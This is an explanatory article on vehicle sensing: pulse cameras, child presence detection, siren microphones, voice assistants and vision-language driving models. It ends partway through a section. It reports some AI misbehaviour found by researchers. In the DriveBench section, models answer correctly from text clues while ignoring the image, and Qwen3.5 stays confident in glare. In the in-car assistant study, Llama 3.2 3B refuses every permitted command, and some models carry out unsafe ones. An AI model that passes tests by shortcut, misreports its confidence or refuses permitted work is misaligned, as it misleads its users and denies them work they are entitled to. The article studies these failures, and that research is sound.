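*Driver state monitoring*, a product page from the Swiss technology developer CSEM, describes a pulse-measuring camera with 940-nanometre lighting that CSEM validated in simulators and clinical studies with more than 100 participants. Given the gap between indoor and road results above, those tests provide little evidence of accuracy in traffic.

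### Reporting no reading

A *signal-quality index* is a score for how far a stretch of data can be trusted. Software can calculate it from how sharply one rhythm stands out from the rest, or from whether the forehead and both cheeks give the same rate. If the score is too low, the car reports "no reading" instead of a number that may be wrong.

Based on the road results, a perfect index that kept only readings within 5 bpm of the truth would discard 43% of the time with exposure set from the face and 75% with auto-exposure. A real index makes mistakes in both directions, so the next table assumes one that keeps 80% of good readings and 20% of bad ones.

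| Exposure | Good readings before filtering | Readings discarded | Good readings among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 24.9% | 65% | 57% |
| Set from the face | 57.2% | 46% | 84% |

Even if two thirds of the readings from the camera with auto-exposure were discarded, more than 40% of the remaining readings would be wrong.

An index is also easier to calculate in a study than in a car. Wang, Cai and colleagues measure the strength of the pulse signal around the heart rate from the ECG. A car has no ECG, so its system has to treat the strongest rhythm as the pulse. A steady suspension bounce at 80 cycles a minute could therefore get an excellent score.

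### A driver who falls ill

European rules for automated vehicles list "sudden sickness" among the driver states a car must assess, according to Fraunhofer IOSB. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that continuous heart monitoring could give early warning of cardiac arrest or stroke. But both road studies recorded volunteers on ordinary drives, not medical emergencies.

If a driver's heart stops, software that uses a quality index finds no clear rhythm in the video and reports "no reading", as it would in flickering sunlight. It does the same if the driver slumps out of the picture. The car would therefore have to treat a lost signal as a reason to check for other signs of an emergency, such as closed eyes, no steering or no response to a warning.

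As with alcohol sensors, false alarms would be a problem because real cases are rare. If one trip in a million involved an emergency and the system raised a false alarm on one trip in a thousand, there would be 1,000 false alarms for every real emergency. A heart rate of 150 can also come from a near miss or an argument on the phone.

Euro NCAP's 2026 criteria require a car to escalate its warnings to an unresponsive driver and, if necessary, bring itself to a safe stop, according to Smart Eye's *Euro NCAP 2026*. This works without measuring the pulse, whether the driver has had a stroke, fainted or fallen asleep, but it can't recognise a heart attack while the driver is still steering.

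Wang, Cai and colleagues also describe heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between beats, as a measure of fatigue. These changes are usually a few hundredths of a second. Their camera delivers one usable image every 0.067 seconds, and an error of 7.79 bpm at a true heart rate of 70 amounts to 0.086 seconds per beat, so both figures are larger than the typical changes. Based on these figures, eyelid closure is the more practical sign of sleepiness.

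### A child in a parked car

From 1998 to 2025, 1,041 children died of heatstroke in vehicles in the United States, an average of 37 a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of NHTSA's Research on Unattended Child Reminder Systems (UCRS)* (2026). The Luxembourg automobile club ACL, which tested detection systems with other European clubs, reports that a car's cabin passed 45°C within half an hour when it was 28°C outside.

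*Indirect* systems infer that a child may be present, for example because someone opened a rear door before the trip. *Direct* systems use radar, cameras or ultrasound to detect movement or breathing. Since 2025, Euro NCAP has given points only for direct sensing. The share of newly rated cars that have it rose from 12% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*.

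The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026). They cover children up to and including six years old.

| Step | Requirement |
|---|---|
| First warning | Within 15 seconds of locking, lasting at least 3 seconds |
| Second warning | Within 90 seconds of the end of the first, repeated at least every minute for 20 minutes |
| Intervention, for extra points | Within 10 minutes of locking, or 5 minutes after the second warning starts |
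| Child who climbs into an unlocked car | Warning within 10 minutes of the door closing |

The car can intervene by cooling the cabin, unlocking the doors or calling for help. Child detection is worth up to 5 of the 30 points for occupant monitoring. A car that only warns, and only about children left in the rear seats, gets 1.5 points.

Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025) requires manufacturers to submit data for children from newborn to six years old. The hardest cases are sleeping children whose only movement is breathing, at 30 breaths a minute for a newborn and 18 for a six-year-old. All but the six-year-old are covered from the shoulders down by a blanket of at least 70 by 90 centimetres. The newborn also has a sunshade over its rear-facing carrier. Manufacturers must test with the empty seats in different positions, because a front seat pushed back can block a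 sensor's view.

The official laboratory repeats only a few of these cases. It tests a newborn dummy in a carrier, with the carrier either held by the car's seat belt or on a separate base. It also places a three-year-old dummy or a real child in a footwell. If the laboratory tried each newborn case once, a system that detected the baby 70% of the time would pass both about half the time (0.7² = 49%).

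A dummy also breathes more regularly than a baby. Newborns often pause their breathing for several seconds, which takes up much of the system's 15 seconds. Euro NCAP therefore also asks for data from real people. The dummy maker's *All CPD Dummies Now Officially Euro NCAP Certified* (4activeSystems, 2026) announces certified dummies for all ages from newborn to six.

### What the systems miss

The clubs' test, run in the laboratories of the German automobile club ADAC, did not follow Euro NCAP's protocol. It included three cars with direct sensing, the BYD Seal, Zeekr 001 and BMW iX3. All three detected a dummy of a one-year-old, a dog, and a newborn dummy in a carrier held by the seat belt. But they missed the newborn dummy when the same carrier was attached to the ISOFIX points, the metal anchors built into the seat.

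The engineers blamed the newborn's faint breathing and the carrier, which partly shields the baby from the sensor. But both were present in the case that the cars got right. The seat belt is the obvious difference, and the testers suspect that the BMW combines its sensor data with the state of the belt buckle. If so, part of its success with the belted newborn was indirect sensing. A fastened buckle is useful evidence that someone is there, but an open one says little, because ISOFIX carriers don't need the belt. (The method of attachment may also change the carrier's height or angle, which the test can't rule out.)

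GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA used newborn dummies to test radar systems in the Genesis GV70, the Toyota Sienna and other vehicles, and that detection rates varied between vehicles and between seats. A radar that works in one cabin may therefore need separate testing in every model.

Add-on devices that detect weight or the electrical effect of a body can raise false alarms, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Pediatric Vehicular Heatstroke* (2026). ACL gives the example of a bag on the back seat triggering an indirect system. With radar, movement such as wind rocking the car can cause false alarms, though wind rarely keeps the steady rhythm of breathing.

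Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because people park so often. *Real-Time in-Cabin Vital Sensing and Response System Using Ultra-Wideband Radar in Automotive* (Singh, Pandya and Jituri, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in detecting occupants of a Mercedes. If the remaining 3% were all false alarms, a driver who parked four times a day would get about 44 a year, each possibly with flashing lights and a horn. Euro NCAP lets drivers switch the system off for up to 30 days at a time, after which the car must prompt them again.

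*Analysis of Cases in Japan* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) found that indirect sensing could have produced an alert in 13 of 14 deaths, and direct sensing in only 5. However, the analysis counts possible alerts, whether or not a parent would have acted on them. A reminder that appears whenever someone has opened a rear door is a false alarm on most trips, so drivers may stop noticing it.

A draft UN regulation from August 2026 would allow either method, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Children left in vehicles* (2026). The European suppliers' association CLEPA, whose members stand to sell the sensors, argues that systems based on door openings are not enough on their own, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Input for deliberations on Children Left in Light Vehicles* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA plans to ask for public comments on requiring rear-seat detection in new cars.

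## Microphones: hearing sirens outside and speech inside

Sound bends around obstacles that block light, so a microphone can pick up an ambulance behind a building before a camera can detect it. Driverless cars carry outside microphones for this reason. Microphones in the cabin record speech, which cars use to carry out commands and researchers have tried to use to recognise drunk drivers. Noise from wind, tyres and fans is often louder than the sound the software needs, both inside and outside the car.

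### Why cars listen from outside

An emergency vehicle's siren typically measures 118 dB at 3 metres. In open air, sound loses 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so after five doublings, at 96 metres, the siren measures 88 dB. If a closed cabin blocks another 30 dB, a rough but plausible figure, the siren reaches the driver at 58 dB.

Stefanakis, Kalaitzakis and colleagues (2025), in *CAVEMOVE*, measured 65.5 to 70.5 dB of noise inside four cars travelling at 90 km/h with the windows closed. The siren would therefore be roughly 8 to 12 dB quieter than the cabin noise, and would reach 68 dB only when the ambulance was 30 metres away. An ambulance approaching from behind 40 km/h faster than the car would cover that distance in 2.7 seconds. Most drivers would notice the siren somewhat earlier, because its sound is concentrated in a narrow range of pitch while road noise is mostly a low rumble.

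A microphone on the outside of the car avoids the 30 dB loss, so by the same rule of 6 dB per doubling of distance, the siren would still measure 68 dB about 950 metres away. In practice the range is much shorter, partly because of wind. The pressure of moving air rises with the square of its speed, so wind noise at the microphone increases by about 12 dB when the car's speed doubles. To make up for that, a siren would have to be a quarter of the distance away.

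Microphone housings also have to keep out water and dust without adding wind noise. *Building Ears for Robots* (Zhong, 2023) describes housings from the robotaxi company Zoox that borrow from the structure of barn owl feathers and withstand high-pressure water jets. Zoox tests them in wind tunnels, including one that fits a whole car in simulated rain. Because the car body blocks sound from the far side, Zoox spreads six pairs of microphones around the vehicle. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has corner microphones that can handle at least 130 dB without overloading. A strong gust could otherwise drown out a siren completely, much as low sun saturates a camera's pixels.

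### From sound to direction

Siren detection software usually converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. An American "wail" appears as a slow curve up and down, a "yelp" as a rapid zigzag, and a German siren as two alternating steps. A neural network can learn these shapes from labelled recordings, but one trained only on American sirens may miss a German one.

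*Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a siren detector for Apollo, an open-source driving platform. The detector takes 1.5-second clips from eight microphone channels, filters out frequencies that sirens rarely produce, and estimates whether there is a siren, where it is and how far away. Each clip contains several yelps but only part of a wail, which takes a few seconds to rise and fall.

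Movement also changes the siren's pitch. When an ambulance travelling at 80 km/h and a car travelling at 50 km/h approach each other, the pitch heard at the car is about 11% higher, or nearly two semitones. The software therefore has to recognise the siren's pattern at a range of pitches. Distance is harder to estimate because a far siren sounds like a quieter one nearby. An error of 6 dB in the assumed loudness doubles or halves the estimated distance.

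Direction comes from differences in arrival time. Sound from one side reaches the nearer microphone first, by

Δt = d × sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the microphones, θ is the angle from straight ahead and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With two microphones mounted 30 centimetres apart across the car and a siren 30 degrees to the right, the delay is 0.44 milliseconds. At the 48,000 samples a second that Apollo's detector records, that is 21 samples, enough for a good estimate.

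However, a siren 30 degrees to the right of straight behind produces the same delay. A third microphone that is not in line with the other two resolves this ambiguity. Software can also resolve it by comparing readings as the car turns, because the delay changes in opposite directions for a source in front and one behind. Zhong combined such readings in earlier work on a robot with a rotating head.

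Echoes can cause even a good microphone array to misjudge a siren's direction. If a building blocks the direct sound, the strongest sound may be an echo from a wall across the street, and the software places the ambulance there. A song containing a siren, played loudly in the next car, can cause a false alarm because it has the right pattern and comes from a real direction. Requiring the cameras to confirm flashing lights would remove that false alarm, but the car would lose the benefit of hearing an ambulance around a corner. As with radar and camera in emergency braking, the rule for handling disagreements between sensors determines whether false alarms or missed detections are more common. Slowing down on sound alone suits an uncertain detection because it causes little disruption if the detection is wrong.

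### Waymo's encounters with emergency vehicles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has no driver in its cars to hear a siren. Waymo (2017) announced sensors that could pick up sounds twice as far away as its previous ones could, and said it was training its software to tell where a siren was coming from. Direction matters because a car might pull over for a siren behind it but yield at an intersection for one ahead. An early safety report, quoted by Police Magazine, put the detection range at "up to hundreds of feet".

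Waymo's current system has several microphones, which the company calls external audio receivers, around the sensor dome on the roof (Waymo, 2026). They are positioned to locate sirens and reduce wind noise at high speed, and they also listen for railway crossings. Waymo says the car can "often" hear a siren and tell which way it is travelling before seeing the vehicle, but it does not say how often, from how far or with how many false alarms. Waymo (2024) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had found its first responder programme consistent with industry standards, but that finding does not measure how reliably the car detects sirens.

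Waymo's cars have nevertheless got in the way of emergency services. At about 2 a.m. on a Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger in Austin, Texas, stopped across the street in front of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. An officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and then moved the car to a parking garage, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The local ambulance chief, Robert Luckritz, said crews were on scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the delay had affected patients, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*.

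On 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo got into a standoff with an Austin fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway with its lights flashing, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. Woodard (2026) reported in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* that in November, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around police cars during a traffic break, in which officers hold back or slow the traffic behind them.

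None of these cases shows that a microphone missed a siren. In both Austin cases the emergency vehicle was close to the car and visible, and by Waymo's account the car was already trying to make room for the ambulance. A car can infer from a siren that an ambulance is near, but not which gap its driver intends to use. Police can also run a traffic break without a siren. The problem was more likely in how the cars used the information they had, although only Waymo's logs could confirm this. These cases can't provide a failure rate, just as the videos of sleeping Tesla drivers can't, and Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026.

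Regulators have responded to driverless cars interfering with first responders, whatever the cause. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from the cars' makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas will require licences and emergency response plans for robotaxi fleets (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

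### Speech in a moving car

Inside the cabin, the main difficulty is the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the level of the driver's voice minus that of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the voice. The table gives the ranges that Stefanakis and colleagues found across their four cars for a driver speaking at normal volume.

| Condition | Cabin noise | Voice relative to noise |
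|---|---|---|
| Parked, windows closed, fan off | 43 to 49 dB | +16 to +22 dB |
| Parked, windows closed, fan at second setting | 61 to 72 dB | −9 to +4 dB |
| 70 km/h, windows closed | 63 to 71 dB | −3 to +1 dB |
| 70 km/h, front windows open about 10 cm | 68 to 73 dB | −7 to −5 dB |
| 100 km/h, front windows open about 10 cm | 73 to 76 dB | −10 to −9 dB |
| 110 km/h, front windows fully open | 77 to 84 dB | −17 to −13 dB |

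Opening the front windows slightly at 70 km/h lowered the speech-to-noise ratio by 2 to 8 dB, depending on the car. People raise their voices in noise, which could recover up to about 10 dB, but not enough for the last row. Fan noise can also be as loud as driving noise.

To see how this affects recognition, Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions*, mixed 20 spoken sentences with noise recorded in three cars. They transcribed the result with the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken, rose with the noise from idling to 60 and 120 km/h. The microphone's frequency range made no clear difference. Carmakers may therefore gain more from reducing the noise that reaches the microphone than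 from buying one with a wider range. (The sentences are a standard set, and Whisper may have seen them in training, which would make the recogniser look more robust than it is.)

Speech recognisers make more errors when several people talk at once. For *AISHELL-5*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 260 people talking freely in Mandarin, in groups of two to four, in a hybrid car. Windows, speed, air conditioning and music varied between sessions. After extra training on the car recordings, the best recogniser got 16.7% of characters wrong when the software was given the start and end times of each person's speech. The error rate rose to 47.2%, including words attributed to the wrong person, when the software had to work out who was speaking when. Short commands should be easier to recognise than conversation, and each test set had only six speakers.

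Dai and colleagues do not report results separately by speed or window position, and their participants had no notable accents. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests accents and background noise separately because good accuracy on clean speech doesn't necessarily carry over to either. None of these studies reports an error rate for accented speech in a moving car, so a driver with a strong accent cannot infer much from them.

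Carmakers care most about whether the car performs the right action. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026), from a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, tested this with about 30,000 requests for cars, homes and wearable devices, spoken by synthetic voices with added noise. One system that combined Whisper with a language model chose the right function for 87.9% of short commands such as "Open the trunk", but its accuracy was 50.5% when a second voice in the background gave a different command. In a car, that voice could come from a radio or a passenger.

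Accuracy also fell markedly as Pahwa and colleagues added noise. In their noisiest test, the noise was 5 dB stronger than the speech, roughly the level in a car at 70 km/h with the front windows slightly open. They tested only openly available models, and carmakers may have better ones.

### "Turn off the reading light"

The type of speech recognition error matters as well as the number. *REMORA* (2026), a study of a voice assistant for personal memory, found that noise made a recogniser substitute wrong words far more often than drop them. A wrong word can be harder to catch than a missing one, because the command may still be complete and plausible, with no gap for the software to ask about.

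On 25 February 2026, someone in a Lynk & Co Z20 on an unlit Chinese motorway asked the car to turn off the reading light, and the headlights went out. Voice commands failed to turn them back on, and the car hit a guardrail. City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026) reports that the software interpreted the request as "turn off all lighting". If so, it may have recognised the words correctly but misinterpreted them. Global Times reported that Lynk & Co apologised the next day and issued an update that lets drivers switch off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving.

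Owners of other cars then tried similar commands. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported the following results.

| Car | Voice command to turn off headlights while driving |
|---|---|
| Tesla | Asks the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Works only in Park |
| XPeng | Works only through a shortcut the owner has set up |
| Zeekr | "Turn off all lights" works |
| Deepal S05 | "Turn off all lights" works |

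*Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that many cars blocked a direct request to turn off the headlights but accepted vaguer requests about "all lights". The carmakers had apparently blocked particular phrases, but they needed to block the action itself. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) describes such a block as a "safety gate" that checks the car's speed and the time of day before the car carries out the command, and refuses or asks for confirmation if the combination is dangerous.

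Misheard speech is a more urgent problem when the assistant uses a language model. Older assistants accepted a fixed set of phrases and rejected most misheard ones, but a language model can find a plausible meaning in almost any sentence. Assistants that use language models also control more functions. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) lists windows, climate, lighting, navigation, charging and communication among the functions of in-car assistants.

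Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features, according to *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well language models decide what to do with a command. Each of its 202 scenarios had a speaker, a vehicle state and a list of available functions, and the model had to choose among seven responses. Under the reference answers, a driver may set the temperature by voice, a passenger who asks a parked car to unlock all its doors has to confirm, and a driver who wants lane assist off at motorway speed has to do it by hand.

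The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, agreed with the reference in 89.1% of scenarios. The three large commercial models each wrongly executed two or three of the 161 commands they should have held back. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run locally if a car loses its internet connection, wrongly executed 22, or 13.7%. The even smaller Llama 3.2 3B refused all 41 commands it should have carried out when given general instructions to be safe.

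Stronger models have appeared since and would probably make fewer of these errors. But the test assumed a perfect transcript and correct information about who was speaking, so it excluded every error described above. Even a model that always makes the right decision will turn the fan up if the recogniser transcribes "down" as "up".

Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer should check each action before the car carries it out. Developers are already trying this on CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants that includes 58 functions and 19 policies. In *Policy as Code* (2026), the rules are program code inside the functions, so the language model can't omit or reinterpret them. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, the model proposes actions, which fixed checks must approve.

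Some actions are safe only if the driver wants them, so the car must ask the driver to confirm them. Suppose the car turns one command in 1,000 into a wrong and dangerous action (an invented rate), and drivers mistakenly approve one such action in 20. Confirmation would cut these errors to one in 20,000 commands. A spoken "yes" gives less protection, because the noise that garbled the command can also garble the answer, or the car can mistake a passenger's "yes" for the driver's. Pressing a button avoids both problems.

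According to City News Service, China plans a similar requirement in standards expected in 2027, which will cover voice control of headlights, braking and steering. While the car is moving, a command to switch one of these off will either not take effect automatically or need a second confirmation plus a physical action, such as moving a stalk. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* lists a related draft on vehicle controls as open for comment until 13 April 2026. Confirmations take some of the driver's attention, so requiring one for every change of radio station would add distraction without improving safety.

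### Adding sound to the cameras

Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) propose in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* that cars combine sound with video from the cameras that watch the road and the cabin, an approach they call L-LIO. They explore it in three pilot studies, on passengers' instructions, traffic gestures and drunk speech.

Annotators watched clips from a public collection of driving scenes and wrote instructions a taxi passenger might have given to produce the car's movement, such as "turn at the stop sign". The researchers gave these instructions to a planning program along with the camera images. The planned path was on average 2.73 metres from the real one, compared with 2.88 metres without the instructions. These averages exclude the program's worst failures without instructions.

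Camera images don't show a passenger's destination, so some improvement makes sense. However, the 5% gain is weak evidence about audio, because the annotators wrote text, with no cabin noise or recognition errors, and had already seen what the car did. Greer and colleagues also found that small differences in wording changed the planned path. They recommend that cars treat passengers' speech as untrusted input and not as a direct control signal.

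The gesture study tested how well vision-language models could classify the gestures of people directing traffic, using only images. The models' F1 scores, which reflect both misses and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for an expert. The models struggled especially to tell whether a gesture was meant for the car with the camera. Greer and colleagues argue that a whistle or a shouted "stop" would help settle this, as it does for human drivers. That is plausible, but they recorded no outside sound, so the study doesn't show that audio would supply what the images lack.

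### A driver's state from the voice

In the third pilot study, 18 people read set phrases aloud before and about 30 minutes after drinking enough to reach the legal limit of 0.08 on a breath test. The phrases included "Hey Lexi set my cruise control at 65 miles per hour". Software classified each recording as sober or drunk. The researchers always tested it on a person whose recordings were not in its training data.

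The best version scored 0.65 on the scale Koch and colleagues used for their camera software, which scored 0.79 at a lower alcohol limit. Three other ways of representing the sound scored between 0.55 and 0.59, slightly better than guessing, which scores 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves, as assumed for the camera software, the best version would catch only about 14% of drunk recordings at a threshold that flags 5% of sober ones.

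Even 0.65 may be an overestimate. Every participant gave the sober recording first, so the software could partly have learned the effects of practice or tiredness. Participants had read the phrases aloud once beforehand, which reduces the effect of practice but not of tiredness. Accuracy also varied widely between participants, and some voices changed clearly after drinking while others hardly changed. Subtracting a sober sample of the same driver's voice, which a car could store, made little difference.

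Driving would make this harder, because people raise their voices over road noise, which changes the pitch and loudness that such software relies on, and a driver who is alone may say nothing for an hour. Greer and colleagues cite laboratory research in which fatigue and stress also altered speech, but note that few studies have compared such measures with how people drive. They recommend using the voice only as weak evidence alongside other sensors, for example to make the car monitor the driver's steering and eyes more closely. At 0.65, the car would still monitor many sober drivers more closely.

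## Vision-language driving models that answer without using the image

Developers feed language models images from a car's road cameras so that the models can describe a scene, answer questions about it or plan the car's path. But most driving is predictable, so a model can often produce a plausible answer without using the image.

### How an image becomes tokens

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes in images and text and outputs text. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. A second neural network, called an encoder, divides each image into small squares and converts each square into a list of the same length. The model processes the image and text tokens as one sequence and calculates the most likely next word of its answer.

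*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports that Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, receives each camera image at 164,000 to 197,000 pixels. If a token covers 32 by 32 pixels, that makes 160 to 192 tokens per image. At that size, an image from a camera with a 120-degree view has about 5 pixels per degree. A car 100 metres ahead spans about one degree, so it would fill only a small part of one token.

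Training adjusts the model until its output matches a set of reference answers. If a question's wording gives away the answer, the model can match the reference without learning to use the image tokens.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) also outputs a path for the car to follow. Alpamayo R1 combines images from several cameras with the car's recent motion and produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, along with a sentence of explanation. LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, can also output a path and a commentary, according to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026).

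### Using the models in cars

Most models in published tests are research software, and their slowness is one obstacle to putting them in cars. In tests by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, Alpamayo R1 took 8 to 15 seconds per plan on a data-centre processor, during which a car at 110 km/h would travel 240 to 460 metres.

Some developers therefore use language only in training. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method in which a language model helps to teach a smaller network, and the car runs only that network, which has no language component. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BLUE* that generating text made a difference on only a small fraction of simulated routes. They added a small program that decides for each image whether to generate text, which made the model 2.5 times as fast.

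According to *ReactBench-AD* (2026), ReCogDrive receives only the current front-camera image, whereas AutoVLA and NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 receive images from several cameras, as well as earlier images. If the front camera failed, ReCogDrive would have no view of the road.

### The DriveBench study

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs' answers about driving depend on the image. Its benchmark, DriveBench, covers 12 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, nine general-purpose models that anyone can download, and two models with extra training on driving data, DriveLM and Dolphins.

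The researchers took 200 moments from recorded drives and wrote 1,261 questions about them. Of these, 400 test perception, such as whether a given car is turning, and 61 ask what other road users will do (prediction). Another 600 ask what the car should do (planning), and 200 ask about its own steering and speed (behaviour).

Each model answered under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption and completely black images. The corruptions imitate weather, darkness, blur, dirt on the lens, dead cameras, lost frames and data errors. Excluding the black images, the set contains 19,200 images, from six cameras at 200 moments under 16 conditions.

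It also contains 20,498 questions, counting those about corrupted images. (The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. The categories for corrupted images add up to 36 more than the stated total, and an appendix gives 1,461 base questions, apparently by counting four planning questions per moment instead of three.)

GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 against a reference answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and the averages over the 12 models, which were calculated from the published scores.

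| Task | All models: clean | All models: corrupted | All models: black | GPT-4o: clean | GPT-4o: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 35.4 | 36.5 |
| Prediction | 40.7 | 37.8 | 24.4 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| Planning | 51.9 | 52.2 | 47.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| Behaviour | 38.6 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 45.4 | 50.0 |

Corrupting the images lowered the models' scores by three points or less on average. Human participants did much worse with corrupted images, and their score on the behaviour questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1. GPT-4o kept its scores even when the images were black, which the models' apparent robustness to fog or blur can't explain.

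Other models scored much lower without images. Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 49.4 to 5.6 on prediction, and DriveLM fell from 44.3 to 4.7. Scores that low may mean the models declined to answer. Declining is the right response when a car's cameras aren't working, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

Scores on the multiple-choice perception questions are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the quality of an explanation. Each question has three options, so random guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

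| Model | Correct with clean images | Correct with black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Human participants got 93.3% right with clean images. The six models score within six points of one another when they have the images, so those scores alone would give a buyer little reason to prefer one model. Without the images, three keep their accuracy and three drop to chance or below.

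The behaviour questions are less informative because GPT-4o did no better than chance on them even with images, so removing the images could hardly lower its score. It answered 25.5% of these four-option questions correctly with images and 24% without.

### Where the guesses come from

Xie and colleagues attribute the results to general knowledge and clues in the text. Many questions name a camera and give an object's coordinates in its image. A vehicle in the middle of the front camera's image is usually driving straight ahead, so a model can often guess its movement from the coordinates. In their analysis, Qwen2-VL 7B's guesses followed such clues.

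The selection of questions may have favoured GPT-4o. The researchers preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly because they reasoned that these must contain enough visual evidence. But a question that GPT-4o answered correctly by guessing from the coordinates would also pass this filter, and GPT-4o would guess correctly again with a black image.

The scoring method also rewards answers that merely sound right. In one example, a model's list of important objects scored 60 out of 100, including 25 for brevity, clarity and grammar but none for precision about movement. Another answer scored 86 when the scoring model had only the reference answer for comparison, and 60 when it also had the question and a description of the object.

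Older measures such as ROUGE-L, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, are no better. ROUGE-L ranked DriveLM far above GPT-4o, mainly because DriveLM had learned the phrasing of the reference answers in training.

### When 90% of the answers are "go straight"

The recorded drives behind DriveBench are mostly uneventful. In the original question set, going straight was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behaviour. A model that always answered "going ahead" could score over 90% on questions about how other objects move.

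Suppose a test has 1,000 images, and the right answer is "go straight" for 900, "left" for 50 and "right" for 50. A program that always outputs "go straight" scores 90% without using the images. A model that uses the images and is right 85% of the time in each group scores 85%, so it ranks below the program. If the test had equal numbers of each answer, the program would score 33% and the model would still score 85%.

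A *blank-image control*, in which testers repeat the test with black images, needs such a balanced test to work properly. On the unbalanced test, the program scores 90% with real or black images. The better model might answer "go straight" whenever it gets a black image, which would raise its score from 85% to 90% and wrongly suggest that the images hurt its performance. On the balanced test, the same behavior would lower its score from 85% to 33%.

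However, balancing the answers doesn't remove clues from the questions. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced their questions, but GPT-4o still answered 59.5% of the perception questions correctly when given black images. Without the black-image test, that score would have looked like evidence that the model was using the images.

### Changing the picture but not the question

Testers can also keep the question the same and change the picture. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) made fog, rain and snow versions of 24 clear scenes and asked six small open models the same yes/no questions about each version. On average, the models changed their answer in 29% of the pairs, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. The paper does not give an ideal figure, but it would be below 100% because some answers, such as whether a traffic light is present,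 should stay the same.

All six models were more accurate at night than on clear days, though night images are harder to read. At night, "yes" is usually the right answer to questions such as whether to turn on the headlights. Moondream, which tended to answer "yes" to everything, got 80% right at night and 37% in clear daylight. SmolVLM tended to answer "no", but it had the same overall accuracy (66.7%) as PaliGemma, whose answers were almost evenly split between "yes" and "no".

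The models showed the same weakness with negation. When the researchers reworded questions so that the right answer flipped, five of the six models scored at or slightly above chance, while Qwen2.5-VL got 73% right.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested newer models on images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens dirt. On questions from French driving theory tests, Qwen3.5 answered 55.8% correctly with clean images and between 53.8% and 56.4% with corrupted ones. The questions partly test knowledge of traffic rules, which doesn't require a clear image.

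Glare lowered accuracy on questions about which objects were present and how many. One model fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, Gemma 4 from 38.0% to 29.8%, and Alpamayo 1.5 from 50.0% to 45.1%. These drops are evidence that the models do use the image when the question depends on it.

Qwen3.5's accuracy fell in glare, but its confidence did not. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 49.5 points with clean images to 63.4 in glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% with clean images and 93% in glare. A car that relied on the model's confidence to detect glare would therefore get no warning.

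Priyadershi and Frtunikj found the same problem in explanations. With corrupted images, Alpamayo R1 still produced phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" with essentially the same confidence. In one case, the explanation no longer mentioned a vehicle ahead, and the model switched from keeping its distance to driving freely.

### Good paths from poor pictures

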